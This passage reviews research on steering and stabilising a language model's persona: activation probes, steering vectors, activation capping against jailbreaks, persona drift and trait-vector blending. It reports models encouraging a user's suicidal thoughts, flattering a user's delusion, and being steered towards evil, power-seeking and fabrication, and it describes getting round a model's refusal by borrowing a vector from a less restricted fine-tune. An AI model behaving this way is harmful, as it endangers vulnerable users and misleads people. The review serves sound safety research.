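Sturgeon and colleagues used only settled questions and told the model that wrote their statements to leave out anything still debatable. A fact may be harder to shift in a model if the training text rarely disputes it. But evidence alone doesn't distinguish the two groups of claims, since the political statements included the false claim that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 US election. The difference may instead come from what people write today. Almost nobody still defends the aether, but many living people assert the voter fraud claim,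 which gives a model many examples of speakers who treat it as true.

The studies also read different tokens. The historical study read the last word of each statement, within the user's message. The political study read the end of the prompt and the conversation study read the answer itself, which should both contain more about what the character will say. Kozlowski and colleagues checked this for their axes. When they averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt, the differences between the personas followed nearly the same pattern (r = 0.95) but were about half as large. Still, a reading from a late token doesn't always follow the character. The improved probe of von Klinski and colleagues reads the token that ends the model's reply, and it still separated true answers from false ones.

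Differences in scoring explain less of the disagreement between the studies. Sturgeon and colleagues compared groups of statements because a chat format shifts all the raw scores, and comparing groups cancels any shift they share. The political study reported each statement's probability directly, so a general shift could have affected its results. But such a shift would move liberal and conservative claims in the same direction, and they moved in opposite directions. The margin in the conversation study is also a comparison, and it still reversed.

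The choice of claims and the choice of token therefore remain the most likely reasons. To separate them, researchers could ask a model playing Darwin about the aether in the format of the political study, then apply a probe at the end of the statement and again at the end of the prompt. If the probe classifies the claim as true only at the end of the prompt, it is probably detecting the answer the model is about to give as Darwin. If it classifies the claim as false at both points, the model is treating settled science differently from ongoing political disputes.

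## Controlling which character a model plays

A developer may want to choose a model's character and have the model maintain it throughout a conversation. A prompt is the simplest way to do this, but other methods offer finer control or a more lasting effect.

| Method | What it needs | What it controls | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text only | Any character the model knows or the text describes | Can weaken instruction-following and accuracy, and may fade |
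| Steering vector | Access to activations, contrasting examples, a search for the right layer and strength | Traits, on a sliding scale | Less relevant and coherent answers as strength rises |
| Feature steering | Access to activations and a trained sparse autoencoder | One narrow effect, which may not match the feature's label | Repetitive text at high strength |
| Activation capping | Access to activations, an Assistant Axis and a limit | How far the model can move from the Assistant | Little or none on four benchmarks |
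| Fine-tuning | Training examples and the ability to change weights | A lasting character, including a named one | New training for each character, and side effects on other subjects |

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that prompts often can't fully override a model's habits, and that fine-tuning is impractical for a service that switches between many characters. Its alternative uses a single number to adjust how strongly the system prompt affects the choice of each word, without training the model or reading its activations.

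Steering reduces the quality of a model's answers in ways that trait scores don't measure. As Bas and Novak increased the strength of their vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, the trait became stronger and then weaker, while coherence fell throughout. Across 50 behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. They steered only at layer 15, so steering at other layers might have reduced quality less.

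Finding a good steering setting also takes time. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation between the gap separating a vector's positive and negative examples and how well the vector worked (r = −0.045). In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, testing 30 combinations of layer and strength in Qwen3 8B took almost ten hours per trait on one processor. Fine-tuning avoids this search, and Open Character Training gave models a more persistent personality than prompts or steering did. But fine-tuning can also change behavior far beyond what was trained, as emergent misalignment shows.

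### How conversations move a model away from the Assistant

A model's character can change even when nobody asks it to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations with the three chat models they had mapped. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and philosophical questions about AI. They then tracked where the replies fell on the Assistant Axis.

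The models stayed within the Assistant's usual range when they helped with coding or writing, but they moved well away from it in the emotional and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Technical questions, editing requests and clearly defined tasks kept the models within that range. The messages that moved them furthest from it disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature or asked it to write in a particular voice.

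The text of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The word "drift" may therefore suggest more momentum than there is. The simulated users' messages may have become more intense as the conversations went on, and the model may simply have responded to each one. Researchers could test this by sending the same message early and late in a conversation.

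Ordinary requests can also return a model to the Assistant character. In one conversation, Qwen began in a role that made it give unethical advice. After several requests for explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

Some of the drift had serious consequences. When a simulated user came to believe they were awakening an AI, Qwen first hedged and later called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another conversation, Llama encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

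A model may eventually drift from the Assistant persona even while coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) studies this drift in long sessions where a model works as a coding agent. It tested a reminder of about 78 tokens that told the model it was an AI assistant and gave an example of the required format. On four strict formats that the example didn't cover, the reminder raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points. A similar exchange that didn't mention the persona worked just as well, so the gain on these formats didn't come from restoring the Assistant persona.

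Models can also drift away from an assigned persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that repeating the whole persona description reduced drift. Using a monitor to time the repetitions gave no further benefit, but instructions aimed at the specific behaviour that had drifted had a stronger effect. The paper warns that a stable persona can still be inaccurate or stereotyped.

### Activation capping

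Ordinary steering towards the Assistant pushes every activation, including those already in the normal range. Lu and colleagues instead set a minimum position τ on the Assistant Axis and changed only the activations below it. They call this activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 5, an activation at 3 along v moves to 5, while one at 7 doesn't change.

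Capping helped only when applied at several layers at once. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The limit, τ, was the 25th percentile of the positions recorded when the roles and traits were mapped, which was close to the Assistant's average position. Many ordinary Assistant activations must therefore fall below the limit and be changed slightly, so "normal range" is a fairly strict standard.

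Capping reduced harmful replies to the jailbreak prompts by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary of the research puts the reduction at roughly 50%. These prompts usually work on uncapped models, so even a 60% reduction leaves at least a quarter of the replies harmful. The researchers also replayed the user messages from the conversations about awakening an AI and about suicidal thoughts, and capping prevented the harmful replies.

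Performance held up on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same jailbreak prompts and benchmarks, so results on new tests might be a little worse. None of the benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where a model may need to move away from the Assistant. In one conversation, capped Qwen still accepted a role but gave ethical advice instead of harmful advice.

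The method keeps a model in one character but doesn't switch it to another. To keep a model playing Darwin, a developer would need a direction that identifies Darwin and a normal range of values along it. Lu and colleagues did not test this.

### Which traits respond to steering

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* tested 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100, first without steering and then with the vector at full strength. The researchers sorted the traits into three groups:

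- **Natural:** the trait scores at least 70 without steering, and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- **Steerable:** the trait starts below 70, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- **Intractable:** the trait starts below 70 and barely rises, or the model won't produce the examples needed to build a vector.

| Traits | Number | Qwen3 8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
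|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Primary-school teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Task-completing agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The natural traits include patience, empathy and resourcefulness, which fit the default Assistant. Exaggeration, flattery and making things up were among the easiest to increase. Bas and Novak similarly found that steering raised the score for making things up by more than 60 points over prompting.

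The natural group doesn't show that the Assistant's good traits are hard to change, because a trait that already scores 95 can rise by at most 5 points, and the researchers didn't systematically test vectors that push traits down. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered in both directions in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering could raise a questionnaire score for attention to other people's feelings from 81.6 to at most 92.4, but could lower it to 39.7.

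The label "intractable" can also reflect the limits of the extraction method more than those of the model. The standard method couldn't produce an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the positive examples. The researchers instead built the vector from a less restricted fine-tuned version and added it to the original model, whose average evil score then reached about 62. Replies varied widely, and in some the model went back to refusing during its reasoning.

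Two limits apply to the whole inventory: the researchers ran no comparison with random vectors, and gpt-oss-20b judged both its own replies and Qwen's.

Steering also works better for some kinds of style than others. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested 36 writing styles in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Vectors for a formal tone, bullet points and capital letters worked well in both models. Vectors for rhyme, screenplays and third-person narration worked poorly, perhaps because they have to affect some parts of a text more than others. Many vectors also had less effect on summaries and emails than on answers to short questions, so a vector that works in one task may need retuning for another.

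### Blending several vectors

A character usually has more than one trait, and the simplest way to combine traits is to average their vectors. *BILLY* does this with viewpoints such as a creative professional's and an environmentalist's, then adds the average at one layer. The aim is to give a single model's output the variety of a discussion among several models.

In a test that asked Llama 3.1 8B to list things with a given property, the average vector raised originality from 2.57 to 4.53 out of 5. A prompt describing several viewpoints scored 3.10, and a discussion among several models scored 3.46. Eleven human raters also preferred the average vector's answers on average, though they judged only three samples per task. Generating an answer with the vector took 19 seconds, compared with 513 for the discussion.

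These results are stronger evidence for the effect of the creative professional vector than for the benefit of blending vectors. Every mixture that included that vector was highly original, and using more than three vectors brought no significant gain. The scores also measured originality and detail, not whether an idea would work.

Combining trait vectors can interfere with the traits. If four trait vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, their average moves an activation only 0.25 along each. Their sum moves it 1 along each, but the total push has length 2 and is more likely to damage the text. Overlap between vectors, like that among the Big Five traits, adds to the interference.

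The vector for a combination of traits may also contain something that the vectors for the separate traits lack. Zai and colleagues scored more than 2,100 fictional characters, as played by a model, on eight psychological tendencies. For 12 pairs of tendencies, they built a joint vector from the characters with the highest and lowest combined scores, then tried to reconstruct it from the two separate vectors. These reconstructed the joint vector better than unrelated vectors did, but left a substantial part unexplained. Some of this is probably noise, since each vector came from comparing only ten high-scoring characters with ten low-scoring ones. The researchers didn't establish whether the unexplained part affects behaviour.

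*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* tested all 171 pairs of its 19 general traits in Qwen3 8B by adding both traits' vectors at full strength in the same layer. Both traits remained strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened by more than 20 points in 40. Those 40 pairs all combined two steerable traits, and some could have failed because the combined vector was too strong. Subbiah and colleagues tried four ways of combining up to four style vectors, including placing them in different layers. With every method, the styles weakened significantly as the number of vectors increased.

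Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, choose a new layer for each trait as the model writes each token. Their method has two stages:

1. While the model reads the prompt, they add the average of the trait vectors at every layer, with a strength that can decrease towards the end of the prompt.
2. While the model writes, they measure the cosine between each layer's activation and each trait vector. They average it over the previous 32 tokens and subtract its usual value at that layer. Each trait then goes to a layer where this number is high compared with the other traits' numbers.

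For example, suppose that at layer 12 the similarity to power-seeking is 0.05 above its usual value and the similarity to wealth-seeking is 0.01 above its own. Power-seeking then has a margin of 0.04 and would be assigned layer 12, unless it had a larger margin at another free layer.

The table shows how steeply each trait's score rose with steering strength in Llama 3.1 8B, using steering vectors built from average activations. The model received the first two traits as part of a set of four, and the last three as another set.

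| Trait | Average vector | Separate fixed layers | SYNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.026 | 0.216 | 0.365 |
| Wealth-seeking | −0.001 | 0.039 | 0.188 |
| Evil | 0.011 | −0.018 | 0.097 |
| Making things up | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.322 |
| Flattery | 0.034 | 0.222 | 0.158 |

SYNC did best in 21 of 28 comparisons across two models, seven traits and two ways of building vectors, and 15 of those wins were statistically significant. The comparison puts the average vector at a disadvantage, because at the same strength setting it gives each of four traits about a quarter of its usual push.

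Choosing layers as the model writes contributed less than the method's name suggests, as was also true of the expert vectors in FOCUS. When Wicaksana and colleagues kept the first stage but fixed the layers during writing, most of the improvement remained. The first stage also uses an average vector, but at every layer. Steering at more layers may therefore matter more than choosing the right layer for each token, which would fit Heyman and Vandeputte's success with steering at every layer.

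### When a feature's label is wrong

Feature steering could be more precise because each sparse autoencoder feature should correspond to a small part of a character. *Many Are My Names* tests whether the features that move Gemma 3 4B between the Assistant and a role work only because their directions partly overlap with the direction from roles to the Assistant. A shift remained after the researchers subtracted the estimated effect of this overlap, so later layers must add to the shift.

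Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active, then test the label by steering at one typical strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows why this may not be enough, using a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on disclaimers such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Subtracting the feature reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label. But the model also wrote as "we" in every answer, compared with 5.6% of answers before, and the text was as varied as usual.

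In Qwen3 1.7B, strengthening a feature with a similar label had the opposite of the expected effect. Disclaimers fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model began to write about contemplation and introspection. This case is less convincing because only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. A check of 50 features in the same model found no other coherent change of this kind, so it isn't clear how common such unexpected effects are.

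Testing features one at a time can also miss damage. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features at moderate strength left answers to ordinary requests intact. Suppressing all three together produced a recipe titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", with placeholder codes in place of content. Such placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 answers, and in 6 of 2,400 when the researchers instead used random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount. Five other sets of three features never produced them, so the effect depends on which features are suppressed.

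Standard checks can also miss less obvious damage from steering. The usual test for broken text looks for very short answers and repeated words or characters. It found no failures in some sets of answers whose vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal. Studies that rely on such checks may therefore underestimate how much steering damages a model's answers.

### Producing a named person without the name

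No published experiment appears to have made a model convincingly play a named individual by changing only its activations, without the name or an identifying description in the prompt. Fine-tuning comes closer, as in the experiments that trained models on facts about Hitler, but it is unclear whether those models really adopt his identity.

Bas and Novak made the most direct attempt to control which character a model plays by changing its activations. Their vectors for public figures worked far worse than prompts, and the answers got worse even when the vectors were applied at low strengths. They tested one layer of a small model, so their result doesn't show that the task is impossible, but Xu's attempt to replace a persona prompt with a stored vector also failed.

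In *DeSRPA*, Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built fictional characters from trait vectors instead. They trained vectors for 30 detailed personality traits in Qwen3 4B and weighted them by ratings of each character. Across 72 characters from films and television, the vectors raised a judge's score for consistent personality from 0.72 to 0.76 but slightly reduced fluency. Most of the characterisation must have come from elsewhere in the system, since the score was already high without the vectors.

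The neurons that Yona and colleagues activated in place of a name are a more promising source of identity. They supplied facts about a person, not speech in that person's voice, but one experiment could test for both. A researcher could tell the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B "You are X", activate the neuron for Abraham Lincoln at "X" and ask who is speaking. If the model answered as Lincoln and kept his manner and opinions in later replies, it would be playing him without his name appearing in the prompt.
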